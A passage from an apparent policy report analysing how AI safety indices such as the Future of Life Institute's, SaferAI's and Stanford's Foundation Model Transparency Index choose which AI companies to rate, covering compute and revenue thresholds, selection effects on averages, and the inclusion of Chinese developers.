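A two-company list is almost certainly out of date. Epoch estimates in a summary of its findings that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in a year, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were already well above 2 × 10^25 in mid-2025. But in the same summary, Epoch still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Guesses about newer models are less reliable. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly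 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How well compute works as a criterion

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider how simple the test is, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. These questions are also useful for assessing an index's selection rule.

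Selecting by compute can give an index advance notice of a new model, because developers have to reserve chips long before a large training run and so know roughly how much compute they will use. The EU relies on this advance knowledge. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or being expected to meet it, which can be before training starts. An index with the same information could start reviewing a company's safety practices before the model existed.

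Training compute is also simple to calculate when a company publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A standard approximation is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

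The weak point of selecting by compute is that outsiders have trouble verifying the figures, because most leading companies no longer publish those details. Epoch has high confidence in only nine of its 33 estimates, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For many closed models, it uses test scores to estimate how much compute the model probably used, based on a curve for each test fitted to models whose compute is known.

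Epoch checked this method on models with known compute and found that it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be below the EU's threshold. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an index relying on that estimate would have included Alibaba by mistake. If the compute estimates come from benchmark scores, an index that uses them is also really selecting companies by capability, and using the scores directly would be more accurate.

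#### Efficient training

Even with exact figures, a compute threshold would miss some capable developers. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Its speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would include o1 but exclude R1.

One way to save compute is distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from its R1 model. The resulting model scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with R1's 97.3 per cent. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5 per cent. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that distillation can probably make training several times more efficient but is unlikely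 to close a tenfold gap in compute by itself.

California's definition counts compute from the developer's own training run and from later changes to the model. It does not mention the compute that went into another company's model when the developer used that model's outputs. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

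Compute can overstate capability as well. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch still considers compute the most important factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Compute identifies the leading group reasonably well but is a poor guide to developers near the threshold.

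#### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed compute threshold lets in more companies every year. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. An old model can also keep a developer on the list long after the developer has stopped competing. Inflection's two qualifying models date from 2023 and early 2024. An index using a compute threshold would have to raise it regularly and count only recent models.

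The alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Epoch counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10 per cent of the compute of the largest run. The largest is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cut-off would be 5 × 10^25. xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would pass. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is at the cut-off, and its later models are very probably above it. Z.ai's largest estimate is 7 per cent of Grok 4's, and Mistral's is 4 per cent. Only the five American-owned companies on the FLI roster would qualify.

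Measuring a company's total compute supports the same conclusion. A figure for a single model's final training run leaves out most of what a developer spends on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing capacity leading developers use for all purposes, and covers the same five American-owned companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

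An index that selected companies by compute would therefore need a separate regional rule to compare countries. Compute would probably work better as an additional way for companies to qualify than as the main one, since it is most useful for finding developers that have released little or nothing.

The new laws may make that easier by requiring companies to identify themselves. Large frontier developers in California must publish a framework on their websites. In New York, they will also have to file a disclosure statement with the state, according to the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU's law requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*. An index could use such documents instead of estimating compute itself,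 but it would still depend on companies reporting honestly.

### Revenue

The American laws use revenue to decide which frontier developers can bear heavier duties. California's statute describes the intended group as "well-resourced" developers. Targeting them makes sense for a law that imposes costs, but a company's resources have less to do with how much the public needs to know about it.

Counting affiliates' revenue makes laboratories in large corporate groups more likely to qualify. Google DeepMind can meet the $500 million threshold through Google's advertising income, while an independent laboratory has to earn that much itself. A company with no product, as Safe Superintelligence was when FLI left it out in 2025, could become a frontier developer by starting a large enough training run, but it would not become a large frontier developer until it or an affiliate had the revenue. An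 index that rated only large frontier developers would leave out the kind of secretive developer that a compute threshold is good for finding.

Revenue figures also lag because the laws use the previous calendar year's total. A fast-growing company could therefore operate for months at a much larger scale before it qualified.

### Market reach

Selecting companies by number of users makes the most sense for harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as privacy breaches or bad advice to someone in distress. It makes less sense for catastrophic misuse, which a single capable user may be able to cause.

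The EU's AI Act takes some account of how widely a model is used. When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Having over a million monthly users is also one of several grounds for including a model in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to its *Data on AI Models*.

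The companies a safety index selected would depend heavily on what it counted. Counting an app's monthly or weekly users favours companies with popular consumer products and misses developers whose models mostly run inside other companies' software.

Companies can rank differently when measured by usage among software developers. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes how much text each model processes. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several of the most popular models there in April 2026 were Chinese. It also calls the ranking somewhat misleading, because most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. An index that treated shares of OpenRouter's traffic as shares of the whole market would probably underestimate Anthropic's share.

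Downloads measure the spread of open-weight models, which matters for safety because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But a closed model has no downloads, however many people use it, and one download of an open-weight model may serve a single researcher or a company with millions of customers.

A download rule would be unstable too, because companies change whether they release weights. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba seemed to be moving the same way, while Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Under a rule based on downloads of new models, Baidu could have joined the roster as Meta left it, without any change in how capable either company's models were.

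## Selecting by what companies publish or submit

Companies have even more control over whether they are rated when an index includes only those that have published a safety document or filled in a report. Such a rule leaves out the least careful developers. Because a company's willingness to publish is part of what these indices try to measure, the rule also selects on the outcome, as statisticians call it, and will probably make the average score too high.

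SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index have both faced this problem and have dealt with it differently.

### SaferAI's twelve frameworks

In a study published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100 per cent if it covered the practice to the highest standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Cohere scored 7, 5, 12 and 7 per cent in the four groups, an average of 7.75 per cent, which rounds to 8.

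| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | Yes | Yes | 10% |
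| Cohere | Yes | Yes | 8% |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Yes | No | None |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | None |

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop risk management. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped write. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement, but it is still a reason to treat G42's rank with some caution.

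The median score of the 12 companies is 18 per cent, because the sixth and seventh, Amazon and Microsoft, both scored 18. Counting the six signatories without a framework as zeros would lower the median of the resulting 18 scores to 13.5 per cent, midway between the ninth and tenth scores of 16 and 11. Counting Alibaba and DeepSeek as zeros too would lower the median of the resulting 20 scores to 10.5 per cent, midway between the tenth and eleventh scores of 11 and 10.

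| Companies counted | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a published framework | 12 | 18% | 19% |
| The same, plus six signatories at zero | 18 | 13.5% | 13% |
| The same, plus Alibaba and DeepSeek at zero | 20 | 10.5% | 11% |

These medians hold as long as companies with no framework belong near the bottom of the table, even if they deserve more than zero. The median for 18 companies would be 13.5 per cent as long as none of the six missing signatories scored above 11 per cent. The median for 20 would be 10.5 per cent as long as none of the eight missing companies scored above 10 per cent.

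Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Adding companies without frameworks can't change that figure, because it uses only the highest score on each criterion. But it would lower the median, so 54 per cent would be four times the median of 18 companies and about five times the median of 20. SaferAI's rule therefore doesn't affect its estimate of what companies could achieve, but it makes the typical company look closer to achieving it.

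### When a zero would be fair

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. SaferAI has since judged only frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework formally commits a company to continuing practices, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish far more than small ones, which could tilt the scores in their favour. And reports on individual models vary in depth, even within one company.

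These are good reasons for ignoring other documents, but they don't justify giving no score to a company without a framework. Stelling and colleagues name the eight unscored companies in a footnote but don't say why they left them out of the table. The most likely reason is that the study was meant to find out what existing frameworks commit companies to. Each of its 780 scores (65 criteria for 12 companies) comes with an explanation and suggestions for improving the document, which would be of little use to a company that hasn't written one.

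On SaferAI's scale, a zero on all 65 criteria would be correct for a company that has published nothing, because a framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice. Published frameworks also get many zeros. Seven of the twelve, for example, scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The zero would not show how safely the company operates. Stelling and colleagues warn that even their existing scores don't show this, because a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a report on the model. SaferAI still gave xAI's framework 16 per cent, because it scores companies' commitments and not whether they keep them.

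Mistral has signed all of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have a framework that regulators can read but the public can't. A score of zero would be fair for what the company has told the public, but it could wrongly suggest that Mistral has no policy.

Inflection has stopped competing at the frontier, so counting it as a zero would lower the median for frontier developers even though it is no longer one. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so zeros would put them level with companies that broke a promise. That is reasonable in a ranking of published commitments, but not in a ranking of how well companies keep their commitments.

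SaferAI could avoid most of these difficulties by listing the eight companies in its main table, marked "no framework", and giving the median with and without them.

### How Mistral lost its SaferAI rating

SaferAI used to rate companies that had no framework. Chow (2024) reported SaferAI's first results, which covered six companies, in the October 2024 TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI scored zero.

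Meta, Mistral and xAI had not published frameworks at that point. SaferAI could still rate them because it considered any public evidence of how companies tested their models for flaws, analysed threats and reduced risk. Meta and xAI later published frameworks and remained in the ratings, scoring 21 and 16 per cent in the latest study. Mistral published none, so it no longer has a rating, and the later table doesn't show that SaferAI had once placed it among the three weakest of six companies.

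The two sets of ratings use different evidence and different scales, so they don't show that Meta and xAI improved. But the contrast with Mistral does show how much the rule matters. SaferAI adopted a narrower test partly to be fair to companies that publish less, and as a result Mistral, which had published no framework, no longer had a bad grade.

The Future of Life Institute grades every company on its roster, whether or not the company has a framework. Three companies failed in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, and two of them, DeepSeek and Mistral, have no score in SaferAI's latest study.

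### How Stanford chooses companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. A foundation model is a large model that many different products can be built on, and the indicators cover what its developer has disclosed about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the selection of companies has changed over three editions.

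In October 2023, the team chose ten companies, searched for public information about them, and sent each company its draft score so that it could object. Companies didn't have to take part. The average score was 37.

In May 2024, the team rated only companies that submitted a report answering each indicator. It contacted 19 developers, and 14 submitted reports. Those 14 averaged 58 on the same 100 indicators. Companies could now earn points by disclosing information for the first time, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators.

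For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to submit reports. Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the share of contacted companies that agreed fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The seven did not include Anthropic, xAI or any Chinese developer, so the team wrote reports itself for six more companies, using public information as in 2023. It chose Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image generation.

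The general criteria in 2025 were that a company should develop prominent foundation models and that the roster should vary by company type, model type and region. The team excluded nonprofit and academic developers, and companies that hadn't released a foundation model that year.

That left ten developers without a score, of which Wan and colleagues name nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

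Not submitting a report doesn't fully explain why these ten companies have no score, because the six that the team researched hadn't submitted one either. The team chose those six for their importance but doesn't explain why, for example, it prioritized Midjourney over Microsoft. Zhipu AI and 01.AI have avoided a score from both SaferAI and Stanford by not producing a document for either.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

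The table gives the scores for both years. Wan and colleagues and Stanford CRFM report some of the 2024 scores only as changes since then. They say AI21 Labs fell by less than ten points, so its 2024 score must have been between 67 and 75. One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the table's scores of 46 and 31 match the published average.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
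|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 67–75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not rated | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Not rated | 14 | Index team |
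| xAI | Not rated | 14 | Index team |

The thirteen scores for 2025 add up to 529, which gives the published average of 40.69. The seven companies that submitted reports account for 379 points, an average of 54, and the other six account for 150, an average of 25. If Stanford had kept its 2024 rule and scored only companies that submitted reports, it would have announced a fall of about four points, from 58 to 54, instead of 17.

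A fairer comparison uses the nine companies that appear in both years. Their average fell by five or six points, from 54 or 55 in 2024, depending on AI21 Labs' exact score, to 49 in 2025. Roughly two-thirds of the overall 17-point fall is therefore a *composition effect*, a change in an average that comes from counting different companies. Five companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, left the roster after 2024. The published averages imply that these five had a mean score between 61 and 66. The four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

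But the average for the nine companies understates how widespread the decline was, because gains of 31 points by IBM and 16 by Writer offset much of the other companies' losses. All the others scored lower in 2025, and the median for the nine fell from 55 to 41. Among the seven companies that submitted reports in both years, the average fell by no more than two points, while the median fell by 15.

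#### Harder indicators

Some of the decline comes from changes to the indicators. Only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024. The team adapted another 36 from the old list and wrote 55 new ones, and it deliberately raised the standard for several. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

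Wan and colleagues therefore also compared companies' answers on the nine unchanged indicators. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on. Both companies submitted reports in both years, so changes in the companies and indicators included can't explain these differences. Transparency declined at some companies, though probably by much less than 17 points on average.

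#### How submitting a report raises a score

The gap between 54 and 25 has two likely causes. Companies that agree to submit a report may be more open in general, and writing the report also earns them points that outside researchers couldn't award.

Some facts, such as how a company organises the staff who build its models, are known only inside the company until it discloses them. A company that trained its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can still get a point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does know. Companies that submitted reports were the only ones to score on 59 per cent of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, 17 per cent of those about the model itself and 22 per cent of those about its use.

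Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by looking at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a model's weights or its terms of use, so outsiders can check them without the company's help. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the overall scores, which suggests that the reports themselves matter a good deal. But every company scored on two of the indicators, terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Without those two, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5 out of 4, so the companies that submitted reports were probably more open to begin with.

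Companies may also score higher if they engage with the team later in the process. All thirteen received a draft score and could respond with corrections or new information. These responses raised scores by an average of almost ten points. Of the six companies that hadn't submitted a report, only Anthropic and DeepSeek responded. They averaged 39, while the four that didn't respond averaged 18. Companies with more to disclose may also have been more likely to respond, so we can't tell from these averages how much responding helped.

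This effect only partly distorts a transparency index. Stanford publishes the reports, so a company that submits one has told the public more. The effect would be harder to defend in an index of safety practices, because answering a questionnaire doesn't make a model safer. The Future of Life Institute has this problem with its survey.

### What a company gains by publishing nothing

If Cohere had published no framework, SaferAI would not have scored it, and Naver would be last. A company that expects to score badly therefore has a reason not to publish a framework, unless the rater also scores companies that publish none.

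The rule can also make the average move in the wrong direction. If Magic, Naver and Cohere withdrew their frameworks, the median for the remaining nine companies would rise from 18 to 20 per cent, although the industry would have three fewer safety policies. If Mistral instead published a weak framework that scored 10 per cent, the mean would fall from 19.1 to 18.4 per cent, although Mistral would have made new commitments.

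There is little direct evidence that companies stay silent to avoid a bad grade. In their refusals to Stanford, companies gave other reasons, though a company with this motive would be unlikely to admit it. The five companies that left Stanford's roster after 2024 had scored higher on average than the nine that stayed, the opposite of what one would expect if weak companies were dropping out. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, such as a change of business.

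Mistral is the clearest example of what a rater can miss. In 2024 it submitted a report to Stanford and scored 55. In 2025 it submitted none, and the Stanford team relied on its own research and gave the company 18. The 37-point fall was the largest of any company. Some of it may reflect the missing report, but some reflects a real change, because the model Stanford assessed in 2024 had open weights and the one it assessed in 2025 was closed. Under the 2024 rule, neither Mistral nor Anthropic would have appeared in the 2025 index.

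The score to assume for a company that doesn't cooperate depends on the index. A zero makes sense in SaferAI's ratings, because a company without a published document has no published commitments to rate. A zero would make no sense in Stanford's index, because nearly every developer publishes something that counts, such as terms of use, and no company has ever scored below 12. A better guess for the ten developers that Stanford left out would be 25, the average for the six that its team researched. Including them at that score would lower the 2025 average from 41 to 34. The guess could easily be too low for a company such as Cohere, which was close to the average in 2023.

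Researching the companies would be better than guessing, and the main obstacle is the work involved. Stanford's team spent weeks on its six reports. It also gave the task to an AI agent, a program running on Anthropic's Claude 4 that searched for information by itself. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and on an average of 8 it missed information that they had found. It also returned material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant, so the researchers still had to check its results. Wan and colleagues still conclude that agents could make this kind of research much cheaper. Newer agents are considerably more capable than Claude 4, so cost is becoming a weaker reason for leaving uncooperative companies without a score.

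## Adding Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they cooperate, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have never answered its survey. Zhipu (now Z.ai), the other Chinese company, is the only one of the nine rated companies to have answered it in every edition. The institute added the three companies in different editions and gave a different reason each time.

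### The stated grounds

The Future of Life Institute included Zhipu in its first index, in December 2024, to make the index representative of leading companies globally. Zhipu was also fairly close to the other companies on capability. On 1 November 2024 its GLM-4 model had 1,234 points on Arena, the lowest score among the six companies' flagship models but only 14 points below xAI's Grok 2 and 66 below the leader, OpenAI's o1-preview. By Arena's formula, GLM-4 would have won about 41 per cent of votes against o1-preview.

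The Future of Life Institute added DeepSeek to its index in July 2025, citing the company's efficient model training and its "growing influence in the Chinese AI ecosystem". DeepSeek had released R1 in January, a month after the index's first edition came out. The institute said it had selected all seven companies for the performance of their flagship models, and gave global representation as a further reason for rating Zhipu and DeepSeek.

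The Future of Life Institute added Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 under the new leaderboard rule. It gave no reason specific to Alibaba or to China, and it listed Z.ai and DeepSeek as qualifying under the same rule. Within a year, its stated reason for rating Chinese companies had changed from representation to leaderboard rank. Alibaba had the strongest case of the three because only it had a model in the reconstructed top ten for October 2025.

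A company chosen by rank is harder to dismiss as a token inclusion, but it can lose its place if its rank falls. In July 2026 the institute made representation a criterion again by requiring at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This guarantees a place for at most one of the three Asian companies on the roster, and DeepSeek stayed through a one-edition exception.

### Why Zhipu came first

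The institute didn't explain in its first report why it chose Zhipu over other Chinese developers, so any explanation is an inference. DeepSeek and Alibaba also had strong models by late 2024, and 01.AI had one in Arena's top ten in June 2024.

Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek and Alibaba had not, and it filled in the 2024 survey, leaving some questions blank. The timing makes both facts weak explanations for the institute's choice. The institute began collecting evidence on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul commitments came out, so Zhipu's signature can't have been the reason if the institute had already settled the roster. Zhipu answered the survey after the institute had selected it, although the institute may have expected it to cooperate.

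The early start may explain more about why Zhipu was chosen. In spring 2024 Zhipu already had GLM-4, which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's R1 was still months away. The institute could reasonably have picked Zhipu if it was trying to guess which Chinese developer would have a very powerful model by 2025, though it doesn't mention compute as a factor.

Choosing Zhipu gave the reviewers an unusual amount of evidence about a Chinese developer. Zhipu reported that it notified the government before large training runs and told it about incidents involving its models. Of the 50 people in its information security centre, 48 worked on content security, meaning control of what its models produce. Zhipu was less open about dangerous capabilities. When asked at what level of risk it would stop releasing a model's weights, it replied that this was "not convenient to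 disclose".

### Grades since 2024

| Edition | Zhipu (Z.ai) | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.11 (D), 4th of 6 | Not rated | Not rated |
| July 2025 | 0.62 (F), 6th of 7 | 0.37 (F), 7th of 7 | Not rated |
| December 2025 | 1.12 (D), 5th of 8 | 1.02 (D), 7th of 8 | 0.98 (D-), 8th of 8 |
| July 2026 | 0.88 (D-), 5th of 9 | 0.47 (F), 8th of 9 | 0.87 (D-), 6th of 9 |

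Zhipu scored higher than xAI and Meta in the first edition. The Future of Life Institute considered giving smaller companies a bonus but dropped the idea. The institute describes the bonus in one place as a third of a point and in another as a third of a grade step, or about 0.1 points. The smaller bonus would have left the ranking unchanged, as the institute says, but the larger one would have raised Zhipu to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32.

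Zhipu's score then nearly halved. Most of the fall came from risk assessment, where it went from 1.55 to 0.35, and information sharing, where it went from a C to a D. The institute had also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that Zhipu had become less careful. The cuts included two of the six indicators on risk assessment, which covered risk assessments before training and access for outsiders after release. Zhipu had reported something on both in the 2024 survey, so it probably lost credit when the institute removed them.

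Both companies did much better in December 2025. DeepSeek's score almost tripled, and at least half of the increase came from risk assessment and information sharing. Reviewers praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all three companies an F for risk assessment, because reviewers found little or nothing of substance to grade. Z.ai and Alibaba both raised their grades for current harms to a C-. Reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected and credited it with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek's grades fell in four of the six domains, including current harms, where it went from a D+ to a D-.

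Alibaba's score fell by 0.11, but it rose from last place to sixth because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. Mistral joined the index below them. Z.ai and Alibaba are now 0.01 points apart, a gap far too small to show which company is safer.

### What the institute changed

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute left its grading unchanged but warned readers about the two Chinese companies' F grades. It conceded that its method was Western-centric and said that self-governance and disclosure are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also said that Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves because China already regulates generative AI. It added that language barriers might have affected its research and that several indicators had limited relevance to Chinese companies.

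For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also gave reviewers a guide to five kinds of Chinese rules: binding national laws, binding local ones, voluntary technical standards, drafts, and policy guidance. The guide explains how much each kind affects companies in practice. For example, companies often follow voluntary standards because officials refer to them when checking compliance with binding rules. Reviewers also received a summary of the relevant Chinese rules with the evidence for each domain.

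The guide doesn't always help the companies. On watermarking, it shows that Chinese developers must label AI-generated content, and reviewers commended them for doing so. On risk assessment, it states that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI but doesn't apply to the models of any of the three companies, which are registered in Beijing or Zhejiang. A draft Shanghai standard lists dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons but requires tests only for cyberattacks.

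The institute also appointed its first panellist based in China, Yi Zeng. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and was then a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He was one of eight reviewers in December 2025 and one of seven in July 2026. Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he marked Chinese companies differently. His influence on any one score is limited. If all eight reviewers graded a domain, one who gave a company a full letter more than the others did would raise its score by only 0.125 points. With three reviewers, the minimum, the increase would be 0.33 points.

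It is hard to say how much these changes helped. Between July and December 2025, Zhipu's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while the scores of the five American-owned companies changed by between −0.06 and +0.32. The guide probably accounts for part of the difference, since reviewers explicitly gave credit for practices that Chinese law requires. But Zhipu had also disclosed more about its risk assessments, and DeepSeek's employees had spoken more openly about frontier risks. The institute had also dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, and in July it had criticised DeepSeek for extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

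The guide and Zeng both stayed for the July 2026 edition, and all three companies' scores fell. By then reviewers were more sceptical about giving companies credit for obeying the law. They said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than any safety leadership of their own. They called it "complete passivity" to leave existential safety entirely to government guidance.

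Some of the changes in December 2025 worked against Chinese companies. The institute added an indicator for signing the EU's Code of Practice and advised all three to consider signing it. But another new indicator, for endorsing the institute's own October 2025 statement against superintelligence, favoured Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed it. The index's stated limitations no longer included the warning about a Western-centric method. The institute presented the regulatory guide as its answer to that problem, but the guide doesn't deal with language barriers or with indicators that hardly apply to Chinese companies.

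### How people responded

The companies have responded to being rated most clearly through the survey. Z.ai has kept answering it despite receiving one F and three grades in the D range. It told the institute in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it had published no safety framework by July 2026. There is little sign so far that being rated has changed what DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes. Among Chinese researchers, Zeng has engaged most directly, by joining the panel and staying on it.

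Journalists have often read the results as a contest between countries. In July 2025 Asianet Newsable put the F grades of "Chinese rivals" in its headline. That December, The Independent reported that Chinese companies had received the lowest overall grades. This was true of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Z.ai scored 1.12, just above Meta's 1.10.

The institute itself grouped the companies differently. Sabina Nong, an investigator there, said in a workshop interview reported by American Bazaar that she saw "two clusters of companies", with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in front and the other five behind. The institute's press release, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), made the same division, putting xAI and Meta among the "stragglers" with the three Chinese companies. This division fits the scores better, because Google DeepMind, the lowest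 of the leaders, was 0.91 points above xAI, while xAI was only 0.19 points above Alibaba in last place.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, focused on American regulation in an interview for Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025). He wanted companies to have to convince experts that their models were safe before selling them, as drug makers must. Chinese companies already have to complete government security assessments before releasing some AI services, although these don't cover the catastrophic risks that most concern Tegmark. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which covered the July 2026 edition, took its headline from a trend the institute had found among the leading American companies.

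### The case for rating Chinese companies

Harm from an AI model can cross borders, most obviously when the model has open weights. Someone in any country can download one of DeepSeek's models and remove its safeguards, and Chinese law will do little to stop them. This is a reason to rate whoever releases dangerous models, wherever they are. It supports choosing companies by capability, with some allowance for open weights, but not reserving a place for each region. On this view, Zhipu may have deserved its place in 2024, but regional representation was the wrong reason to include it.

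OpenRouter's rankings suggest that many people outside China also use Chinese models. Companies can run open-weight models on their own servers, and the developer's privacy policy or legal structure then matters much less to users than how the model behaves. Wide use is a good reason to test the models but a weaker reason to grade everything else about the company.

Rating only American companies would also imply that other companies' safety practices don't matter, or that AI safety is only an American problem. But a low grade based on missing evidence can mislead readers too. The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it has no survey answers from DeepSeek or Alibaba to help. Its scorecard does show which companies responded.

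### The case against a shared rubric

Critics of grading Chinese companies on this rubric can point to indicators designed with other companies in mind. One covers reporting to the G7, to which China doesn't belong, and another covers the EU's Code of Practice. These are two of the ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from zero to an A+ on both would add only 0.14 points to a company's overall score. With those points, DeepSeek would have scored 0.61 in July 2026, which is still a failing grade.

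The reliance on public documents is a more serious problem. Zhipu told the government about its large training runs, but reviewers can't read what a company files with officials. The domain scores from December 2025 give some idea of how much this matters, and Google DeepMind, the lowest scorer of the leading three, is a useful comparison.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
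|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.68 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Current harms | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
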